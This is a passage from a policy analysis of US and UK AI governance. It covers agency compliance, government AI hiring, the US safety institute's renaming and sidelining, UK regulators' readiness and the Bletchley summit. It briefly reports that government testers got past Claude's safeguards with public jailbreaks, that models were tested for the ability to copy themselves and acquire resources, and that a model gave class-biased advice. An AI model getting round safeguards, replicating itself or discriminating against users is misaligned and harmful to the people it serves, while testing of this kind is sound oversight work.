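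Because 26 requirements could not be confirmed, the true implementation rate could be anywhere from 27%, if agencies carried out none of them, to 84%, if they carried out all of them. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may have done more out of public view. They also gave every requirement equal weight, and had few comparable studies from other fields to show whether agencies did worse on AI than on other subjects.

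The public record is much better evidence of compliance when agencies were required to publish something. The Leadership Order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans identifying their legal authority over AI and any rules they intended to make. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan, five did: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development. The other 36, or 88%, included the Departments of Transportation, Homeland Security, and Commerce, which is NIST's parent department.

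The Department of Energy published a plan but wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services had already been working on an AI strategy, so it was able to identify 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of relevant information and four planned regulatory actions.

The Trustworthy AI Order required most agencies to publish an inventory of how they used AI. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that might have been covered, 168 had no inventory. Some of those probably used no AI, but an earlier study had found 49 agencies that did, and 23 of them (47%) had published no inventory. Customs and Border Protection appeared in its parent department's inventory, but the entry left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, which has its own public website.

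Unclear instructions explain part of this. Nobody had published a list of the agencies that owed a plan, and when the researchers asked an official on the responsible committee, they got no answer. The order left unclear whether an agency with no AI had to say so, or whether a department should report for the agencies inside it. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, though they do not rule out other causes. Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order after losing the 2020 election, for example, and agencies may have expected it to lapse. Suzette Kent, the federal government's chief information officer under Trump, later blamed the pandemic and the timing of budgets.

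Several agencies published inventories or explanations after the researchers released their first results in December 2022, so outside attention may have been enough to get those agencies to publish. But they were required to describe the government's own activities, which should be easier than judging a private company's most advanced model.

### Hiring

Daniel Ho, one of the three researchers, testified to the Senate on 16 May 2023, the same day Altman proposed licensing to a different committee. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023) said the biggest obstacle to regulating AI effectively was the difficulty of getting technical talent into the federal workforce. About 65% of new AI PhDs went into industry and 28% into academia, but less than 2% went into government.

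He gave medical device approval as an example of why this matters. The Food and Drug Administration seemed to approve AI devices on evidence from only a few hospitals, although an algorithm that works well in one hospital can do much worse in another. Officials need to know this about machine learning to ask for the right tests.

Pay is an obvious explanation for the shortage, but Ho also stressed working conditions. One Stanford doctoral student gave up on a government agency because its software was decades old and it lacked the chips he needed for AI work. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that higher salaries alone would not keep researchers like him.

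Ho recommended four remedies:

1. Appoint a chief AI officer in each agency, with enough authority to get things done.
2. Create new career paths for technical staff, partly through partnerships with universities and companies.
3. Change how agencies buy AI, with contracts split into smaller parts that officials can assess and audit.
4. Invest in data and computing, including a national resource that would give researchers and small businesses access to both.

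His paper with Lawrence and Cui adds that clearer instructions would be a cheaper remedy. An order should specify which agencies it covers, what counts as AI and what an agency with nothing to report must do.

Biden's order adopted some of this by telling agencies to appoint chief AI officers and announcing a "National AI Talent Surge", with faster hiring and more flexible pay. Government Executive's *The people problem behind the government's AI ambitions* reported in November 2023 that more than 3,000 people had registered for a recent hiring fair for technologists and another 1,500 were on its waiting list. Many people evidently wanted the jobs, but it was harder to get them through what Stanford researchers called a "vast morass" of hiring rules.

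The Office of Personnel Management, which had to help run the surge, was already behind on work required by the AI in Government Act. The act had given it until July 2022 to create a job category for AI specialists and forecast how many each agency needed. In November 2023 it said it had collected figures from agencies and completed a study of AI occupations, but it had not published the findings.

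### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The institute would do much of the technical work that Biden's order called for, including testing advanced models. In 2024 it hired Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who had worked on the order, as director, and Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. Christiano's appointment shows that the government could recruit a leading expert, but also that it was most likely to find one at an AI company.

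The institute had no legal power to demand access to a model. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude and got past its built-in safeguards in most cases.

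The institute could not require Anthropic to do anything about this, however, and either company could have ended the arrangement.

### From safety institute to CAISI

Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. The same month, the press reported that Commerce might dismiss up to 500 NIST employees who were still on probation. NIST dismissed 73 in March. Probation mostly applies to recent hires, so such a plan particularly threatened the institute's team, which had existed for little more than a year.

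In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, and a presentation by NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. In March 2026 the centre's listed focus areas included spreading American AI through the economy, tracking competition with China and protecting US models from adversaries, but none mentioned safety (NIST, 2026).

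The centre's work changed less than its name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two sources who said that the centre had continued to test frontier models as it had under Biden, and reported that Christiano was still its head of AI safety. Many of the dangers that officials had called safety risks, such as cyber and biological threats, are also security threats. The change matters more for dangers such as discrimination, which are harder to classify as security threats.

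CAISI's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post attributed the removal to his earlier job at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. If so, he was disqualified for having worked at a leading developer, where people gain experience that is hard to get elsewhere. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

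### Sidelined in 2026

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the halt would last while agencies carried out Trump's new order on sharing models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The halt may not have covered everything, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

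The centre also had little say when Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month. Transformer reported that the centre's staff seem to have tested Mythos days earlier and that Fall had been briefed on its capabilities, but that the decision resulted from a struggle between senior officials and business leaders. Transformer also said that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weaker evidence, because the companies choose what to include and some of the American findings may be secret.

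Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" then changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce.

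The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that by 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report there informally. Critics feared political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

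Both could happen, since the centre's advice had little influence while it was further away. But political interference is much harder to check for when the findings are secret. Publishing at least a summary of each assessment would reduce that problem without revealing the tests.

CAISSI still evaluates advanced models and has a part in the administration's framework for testing them before release. It also works with private companies on tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The September accord made the centre's purpose less clear, because the companies that signed it promised to hire their own outside evaluators. Those evaluators can see only what the company that hires them shows them, and the company can replace them.

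### Proposals for more money and a legal basis

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer puts its total funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also received half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute has more than three times the centre's staff and about six times its funding, or about eight times if the loan is excluded.

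At a House hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government needed to attract experts for "tours of duty" because they could easily earn more in the private sector. Short stints would make the jobs easier to fill, though staff who expect to return to the industry may be reluctant to offend it.

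Commerce created the centre, and no statute requires Commerce to keep it. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would change that and authorise $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thought the real need was closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources also pointed to a House rule that capped the funding at $20 million.

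A bipartisan group of senators revived a similar bill in February. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the bill would give the government more authority to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows. The audits would partly guard against the risks of relying on borrowed experts.

More money and a permanent legal basis would not oblige a developer to give the centre a model or act on its findings. A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would partly address this gap. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors, whom frontier developers would have to hire. The draft would still let developers ignore the auditors' recommendations.

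## The UK white paper and its reliance on existing regulators

British ministers chose to rely on existing regulators. Unlike NIST, these regulators had legal powers in their own fields, but they often knew little about AI. The science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, issued a white paper on the approach on 29 March 2023. British white papers set out government policy, often ahead of a bill, but *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) explained why ministers did not want a bill yet.

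The government also did not want a new AI regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority would deal with AI in banking, for example, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency with AI in medical devices. Two other bodies work across the whole economy: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the law against discrimination.

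### Five principles without legal force

Ministers asked each regulator to apply five principles within its own field:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and withstand attack, and regulators may need companies to test this regularly.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
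- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Someone should clearly be responsible for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The principle on redress created no new rights. Someone wrongly rejected by a lender's algorithm would have the same remedies as before, although regulators were supposed to explain them better.

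The white paper's principles did not bind regulators. Ministers expected to introduce a duty to have "due regard" to them later, when Parliament had time. Under that duty, a regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still conclude that its field needed no action. If monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles anyway, ministers would not introduce the duty.

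The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used a fictional recruitment company to show how this was meant to work. The company's software shortlists job applicants and might discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. The EHRC, the ICO and the inspectorate for employment agencies could write joint guidance on what to tell applicants, how to check for bias and how rejected applicants could complain. The company would then have one document to follow instead of three. But the three bodies would first have to find the staff and time to write the guidance, and they were not obliged to write it.

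### The reasons for waiting

The main argument for relying on existing regulators was that AI's risks depend on how it is used. A chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice, and a medical regulator is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge that advice. Ministers also feared that a law written too early would burden companies and be hard to change as the technology developed. They were especially concerned about small firms, since almost 99% of businesses in the digital sector had fewer than 50 employees in 2019.

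Relying on existing regulators let the UK government avoid a precise legal definition of AI. The white paper instead describes AI by its *adaptivity*, meaning that a system learns patterns its programmers may not have foreseen, and its *autonomy*, meaning that it can make decisions without a person's ongoing control. That is enough for guidance, but a company facing a fine would want a clearer definition.

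Businesses had told the government that they struggled with a patchwork of overlapping rules and that uncertainty was slowing them down. Optional principles that each regulator interprets for itself could add to that patchwork, which weakens the argument about small firms. Ministers therefore planned central functions inside government to coordinate the regulators' work. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for conflicts between regulators, track new developments and help companies understand the rules. The government might later hand these functions to an independent body.

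The risk register was to include unlikely but very serious dangers, such as existential risks from AI. If a risk fell outside every regulator's remit, officials would suggest how to close the gap.

The department had already found such gaps. Legal services regulators, for instance, oversee only six types of work, which do not include writing wills, so a company could sell an AI system that writes wills without their oversight. The principles could not fix this, because a regulator that tried to enforce them beyond its existing powers might lose in court.

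### Foundation models as an exception that ministers postponed

Foundation models were the hardest case for a system that regulated AI according to how it was used. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that no single regulator was likely to have large language models directly within its remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it.

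Ministers nevertheless thought it premature to regulate these models. They worried that placing too much responsibility on developers for how other companies used the models would hamper innovation. They also pointed out that researchers still disagreed about how the models worked and what they could do.

The white paper suggested that government could monitor large models by the compute used to train them, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size, but it set no threshold. Biden adopted the idea in another form seven months later. The department asked the public for views on measuring compute and warned that the measure would become less useful if more development moved to open-source models.

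### What regulators' own staff said about their readiness

The government had evidence about the regulators' weaknesses before it published the plan. Its Office for AI had commissioned *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 Alan Turing Institute study that drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. A working group of regulators convened by the ICO advised the researchers throughout.

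They asked how well regulators could oversee other organisations' use of AI, and how well regulators could use it themselves. They found significant gaps in both, across the regulatory system as a whole, within individual organisations and among the people working in them. Many regulators were at an early stage. Common problems included a lack of knowledge and skills, poor coordination, difficulty managing change and a shortage of resources. Regulators also struggled to attract and keep talented staff.

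Interviews are useful for identifying the obstacles people face, but they do not show how many regulators could competently examine a particular system. Staff also have a reason to report a shortage of resources. Still, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reached a similar conclusion in its white paper, describing potential gaps in AI expertise and organisational capacity at many regulators, though not all. It had evidence that the shortage of technical experts was mostly a recruitment problem, because regulators were competing for too few candidates.

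The Alan Turing Institute proposed a shared hub that would train regulators' staff, build tools, map risks and pool experts. Regulators would join voluntarily, and a politically independent centre of excellence in AI would host it. The Turing Institute itself fits that description quite well, so it had an interest in the recommendation. Sharing experts is still sensible, because a small regulator may need a machine learning specialist for only a few weeks a year. Ministers kept a common pool of experts as an option but put the central functions inside government, where they would be less independent.

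### Ada Lovelace's three tests

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023) assessed whether the plan's principles would cover the whole economy, whether regulators had the powers and resources to apply them, and whether all this would happen quickly enough. It drew on desk research, expert workshops, a public survey and a legal analysis by the law firm AWO.

Existing regulators covered the economy unevenly. Finance and pharmaceuticals had strong regulators, but nobody had clear overall responsibility for AI in recruitment, retail or much of the public sector. If a government department used AI to look for benefit fraud, it was unclear who would make sure it followed the principles.

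Regulators' powers also varied. A regulator may need to see an AI system's code and data to audit it, but education regulators, for example, could not compel organisations to provide them. A regulator might have to ignore a principle that conflicted with its existing legal duties. Even a legal duty to have regard to the principles might change little, because a regulator could satisfy it by stating that it had considered them. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted regulators to report to Parliament on their progress against set targets.

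The institute expected the first version of the framework to be ready only in mid-2024. By then companies would have built the new models into everyday products, and bad practices would be harder to change. It asked the government to require reports from foundation model developers and to plan for legislation on these models as soon as possible.

The survey suggested that the public would support stronger rules. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% of respondents chose laws and regulations. An independent regulator was also the most popular choice for ensuring AI is used safely, at 41%. These answers show a general preference rather than support for a particular bill.

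### The worker whose shifts a computer assigns

AWO's analysis gives a more concrete sense of the problem. The firm considered three situations in which AI might harm someone, and asked how well the law would protect that person if ministers carried out their plans. The Ada Lovelace Institute reproduced its ratings:

| | Tool that manages workers' shifts | Mortgage assessment using biometric data | Chatbot advising benefits applicants |
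|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements to consider before using the tool | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

Suppose the software that assigns shifts at a shop starts giving a worker fewer hours after she turns down several late shifts to collect her children. She loses pay and can no longer predict when she will work.

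Data protection and equality law place some requirements on her employer before it uses the software, but they do not ban it or cover all the possible harms. No regulator has general responsibility for shops, so prevention depends on the ICO and the EHRC. Neither is likely to know about this shop unless someone complains, and AWO thought both did not have enough powers or resources. It also thought money was only part of the problem, writing that the two regulators "have not always made full use of the powers they have."

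The worker's payslip would show that she had earned less, but not why the software had cut her hours. Without knowing why, she would struggle to prove that the software had treated her unfairly.

If she obtained the evidence, her remedy would depend on the kind of harm. She could go to an employment tribunal if the software had discriminated against her, for example because of her sex, or in some circumstances if she had been dismissed. She would have to bring a civil claim for a breach of data protection law, and that takes time and money. If the software had only given everyone worse and less predictable hours, she would probably have no claim, because the law AWO examined does not protect workers against a general decline in working conditions.

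The mortgage applicant is better off because the Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers over lenders and the Financial Ombudsman Service resolves complaints for free. But the ombudsman only helps people who know something has gone wrong, and AWO thought the mortgage applicant would find this especially hard to discover. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended piloting a similar AI ombudsman for people in sectors that have none. This would help the shop worker with the cost of a complaint, though she would still need better access to information about the software.

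AWO's ratings are lawyers' judgements about hypothetical cases, and they assume that Parliament would pass a data protection bill then under discussion. That bill lapsed before the 2024 general election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions.

The ICO's more recent work on recruitment raises some of the same issues as shift management. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its discussions with more than 30 employers. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, it found that employers often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. In the ICO's *Key findings*, employers also said the tools sped up hiring and improved retention.

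This shows that a regulator can find bad practice when it investigates, which is a point in favour of the government's approach. But the findings came three years after the white paper and concern a small group of employers. The ICO also does not count every automated rejection as a decision. If software rejects an applicant for lacking a required qualification, the ICO treats the result as an outcome, because the software is applying a fixed rule without evaluating the person. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves some automated rejections outside the safeguards for automated decisions.

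### Ofcom's evidence to MPs

On 25 October 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the heads or senior staff of several regulators about whether they could regulate AI. The witnesses included the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, and officials from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority. Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, gave the clearest account of the strengths and limits of the government's approach.

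Ofcom's witness told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the regulator was broadly equipped to regulate AI in its field, because its legal powers apply to services such as broadcasting whatever technology they use. About 50 of its roughly 1,350 staff, just under 4%, worked on data science and machine learning, and others had related technical skills. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, suggested that this was a small number, she replied that it was enough for now. But the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget flat in cash terms for many years, and she said Ofcom would need more money if ministers asked it to do more on AI.

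Clark then asked about deepfakes, fake recordings that appear to show real people. Ofcom could act against a broadcaster that showed one. The Online Safety Bill was also about to give it powers over social media companies and a duty to make them tackle foreign interference in elections. But it had no general power over disinformation, so it could not pursue the many amateurs who might make deepfakes. Clark asked how Ofcom could support an approach without new legal powers when it lacked the power to deal with such an obvious problem. He argued that horizon scanning was "impotent" if the regulator could not act on what it found.

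Dawes answered that putting the five principles into law would not help with deepfakes. A duty to consider fairness or transparency does not give a regulator power over people outside its remit. Parliament would have to pass a specific law. It had recently debated disinformation and decided against making it an explicit harm in the bill, partly to protect freedom of expression.

She was right about the principles, and her answer is a good defence of ministers' decision to leave them out of law, but it supports the wider plan less well. If a regulator needs a new law to close each important gap, the plan depends on officials finding gaps early and Parliament acting soon afterwards. Clark pointed out that Parliament took so long to regulate online harms that companies had already built their businesses.

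The Online Safety Bill shows how regulation by sector can work once Parliament has legislated. Katherine Fletcher, an MP, asked about chatbots that encourage people to harm themselves. Dawes said that a social media company adding a chatbot would have to reassess the risks and share the assessment with Ofcom. Fletcher worried that a company could say it had not known what its model would do. Dawes replied that the company would have to explain why it had not known, and that Ofcom could require audits.

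### Ten million pounds for the regulators

Ministers replied to their consultation in February 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI regulation* (2023) page records that they had received 409 responses and consulted 364 people through meetings and workshops. In her foreword to the department's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), Donelan said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the approach. Their support is unsurprising, because the approach had not yet imposed any new duties on them.

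The government kept the principles voluntary for regulators. Many respondents saw benefits in a legal duty, but ministers still found the flexibility useful and promised to keep the question under review. They also promised to examine gaps in regulators' powers, set up a steering committee and consult on the risk register. They had already recruited a team to monitor risks across the economy.

The UK government asked 14 regulators to publish plans by 30 April 2024. Each plan was meant to describe the AI risks in the regulator's field, what the regulator was doing about them, how its skills compared with what it needed, and what it intended to do over the next year. The request was useful because the public could compare the regulators' own accounts of their readiness, but it was not binding, and the regulators could decide for themselves what to include.

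Ministers also announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. The government wanted regulators to work together on research and practical tools rather than divide the money equally. That makes sense for a small fund, but it does not give each regulator a permanent team. An equal split among those 14 bodies would be about £714,000 each, enough to employ seven specialists for a year at £100,000 each. The same announcement included £80 million for nine AI research hubs, and ministers had already given £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute.

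In May 2024 the Commons committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". Labour won the general election in July, and in January 2025 its ministers accepted a recommendation to fund regulators to build up their AI capabilities. The recommendation came from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and did not include an estimate of how much money the regulators needed.

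### The bill that did not arrive

In March 2023, ministers thought it premature to regulate the most capable AI models. In its February 2024 response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose AI, and argued that every country would eventually need to legislate. Ministers still wanted to understand the risks better first, and said they would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

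It is sensible not to write detailed rules before anyone knows what they should require. But ministers could have legislated earlier to get more information about the risks they wanted to understand, for example through the duty to report large models that they had suggested in March 2023.

Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek to legislate. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

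Regulators' resources came up again in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords. On 14 September 2026, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and for the single regulator that ministers had rejected in 2023.

The committee's proposal and Labour's earlier promise address different problems. A bill limited to the most powerful models might let officials examine the developers that sector regulators cannot reach, but it would do little for the shop worker, because the software that sets her shifts probably does not use such a model. A single AI regulator could take her complaint, demand the software's records and use what it learned to examine other employers.

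A new general AI regulator would also need the medical and financial regulators' knowledge of their fields, and would have to avoid the difficulties that AWO identified at the ICO and the EHRC, which cover the whole economy with limited staff and information. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a more modest "backstop" regulator that would apply the principles only where no other regulator clearly could. This would leave the Financial Conduct Authority in charge of mortgages and give a shop worker with no clear regulator a body to complain to. The backstop would still need new legislation and its own budget.

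## The UK taskforce, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

British ministers asked existing regulators to manage AI with the staff they had, but they also paid for a new technical team to study the most capable models. In spring 2023 they announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November.

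The taskforce's purpose also changed. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament in September 2023, the government had set it up to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI". By then Hogarth described his job as building a research team that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. That is a much narrower job, and a few dozen good researchers can start on it.

### Hiring from a standing start

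When Hogarth arrived, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth measured progress by the team's total years of frontier research experience, which he published in regular reports.

| Date | Combined experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 years | Not given |
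| October 2023 | 150 years | Not given |
| January/February 2024 | 168 years | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | More than 30 |

The first two totals come from the Frontier AI Taskforce's September report (2023), and the third from its October report (2023). The 2024 figures come from Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

Combined experience is a crude measure. A professor with 15 years' experience adds as much to the total as five researchers with three years each, even if the professor works part-time. The total is also weak evidence of whether the team can design a good test. Growth in the total slowed sharply after the autumn, from 100 extra years in seven weeks to 18 in about three months. Two prominent early recruits, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, had stepped back by February. But going from one researcher to 23 in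 eight months is fast for any government, and headcount is harder to inflate than combined experience.

Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government", and much of the hiring was unusual for the civil service. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. Hogarth put application links in his progress reports, and on a trip to California he found that researchers he had never met were urging colleagues to join. He relied on the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, to get things done in Whitehall.

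The Treasury controlled the taskforce's spending as it did the rest of the department's. Staff had to follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest and the usual restrictions on jobs they could take after leaving.

The taskforce also drew on the expertise of partner organisations. Hogarth (2023) listed 11 by the end of October, and there were more than 20 by February. One partner, ARC Evals, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources.

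### Why researchers accepted lower pay

Hogarth said persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of building the taskforce. Companies paid far more and offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", he wrote in the October report.

The mission can't be the whole explanation, because public bodies elsewhere also had important work to offer. In June several large AI companies promised the taskforce early and deeper access to their models, which would let its researchers study systems that most academics could not. The prime minister's data science team also helped provide it with computers, and the taskforce supported the construction of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The Stanford student who gave up on a US agency because of its outdated computing would have had less reason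 to leave the taskforce.

The funding was large and fairly secure. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, told MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years and that ministers had promised to continue funding at that level until the end of the decade. The US institute's supporters, by comparison, were asking Congress for $10 million. Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as the science secretary, so recruits had reason to expect that someone powerful would read their findings. Being in London also helped, because one of the few companies able to train frontier models was based there.

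Each good appointment made the next one easier. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might hire some good people but probably never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024.

Most of this evidence comes from Hogarth and his colleagues, who had an interest in presenting their work as a success, but outsiders have broadly agreed with them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. This approach would be hard to repeat at the ICO or the EHRC, because fourteen regulators could not all report to the prime minister and they had £10 million between them.

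### Twenty-eight countries at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended, along with the EU, leading AI developers, researchers and some civil society groups.

The taskforce's researchers opened the discussions with short demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when messages suggested the user was working class. Mian acknowledged that much of this early work had not been peer reviewed.

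All 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. It describes frontier AI and its risks, from a terrorist using it to build a biological weapon to existing social harms becoming worse. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, cooperating where appropriate. The following week, Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration was a public statement, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations.

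At Bletchley, governments agreed to nominate experts for a report on the state of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Clifford compared it, with some hesitation, to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. The report would not recommend policies. Countries also agreed to meet again in South Korea after six months and in France after about a year. Aaron Bell, an MP, worried that a document needing the agreement of 28 countries would be out of date by the time it appeared, and Clifford said this was why the second summit would come so soon. An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul meeting, with contributions from 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

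### The agreement on testing before release

The more important result for the taskforce came from a smaller meeting on the second day. Nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The companies were the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU also joined the agreement.

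Clifford gave two reasons why companies should not do all of this testing themselves. They don't have a security service's secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats. And OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious competitor at the time, but it would now lose customers with each further month of testing. Sunak described the problem by saying that companies should not mark their own homework.

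Testers would get a model in the form the public would get it. If a company planned to offer a chatbot, testers could use the chatbot. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model, testers needed to be able to as well, and if the company planned to publish the weights, testers needed the full model. The UK was not asking for the weights of models that would stay private. Clifford also said the agreements included "logging-free access", which kept the testers' questions out of future versions of the model. Otherwise a company could learn from those questions which dangers most concerned the government.

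This is a sensible minimum, but it ties the test to the company's release plan. A tester who sees only the finished chatbot with its safeguards on may learn little about what a thief could do with the weights or how the company uses the model internally.

China signed the declaration and sent a minister to a parallel session on the second day, but took no part in the testing agreement. Clifford denied that there had been a disagreement. He said each side would test its own companies because Chinese and Western developers did not serve each other's markets. That division was reasonable in 2023, but it depended on Chinese models staying in China, and models with open weights can be downloaded and used elsewhere.

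Days earlier, the G7's Hiroshima Process had produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI, such as testing models before release, securing them against theft, reporting their limitations and labelling AI-generated content. The code covers more subjects than the Bletchley agreement but relies on companies to carry out the actions themselves, whereas at Bletchley they agreed to government testing. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, began collecting voluntary reports from companies on how they apply the code.

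### The complaints and the organisers' replies

Some groups complained that the organisers had left them out in favour of technology companies and people worried about extinction. Mian told MPs that reporters had "massively oversold" the division between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risks. In his view, the government's published list of the civil society organisations that attended did not favour either side.

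The testing agreement, though, came from a session with a much shorter guest list than the summit as a whole. Clifford defended the restriction, arguing that intrusive security testing required governments that already trusted one another. He was more open about the exclusion of countries that would use the models without making them. They had asked where they fitted in, and he counted this among the big questions the summit had left unanswered.

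Clifford responded to criticism that the summit had concentrated on future risks by rejecting the distinction between present and future risks, arguing that models due in 2024 were hardly a distant concern. He said bias was a safety risk, and pointed to the session on it and the demonstration about social class. But he acknowledged that the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk.

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, had a better version of this complaint, which was more about what the government was doing at home than about what the summit had discussed. The US administration was drafting detailed requirements for how its agencies used AI in areas such as policing, immigration and tenant screening. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose their algorithms, which had produced only six reports in more than a year. Mian replied that regulators such as the ICO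 were already acting under existing law and that the department was moving very quickly on safety. His reply addressed frontier models rather than Clark's question about how public bodies used AI.

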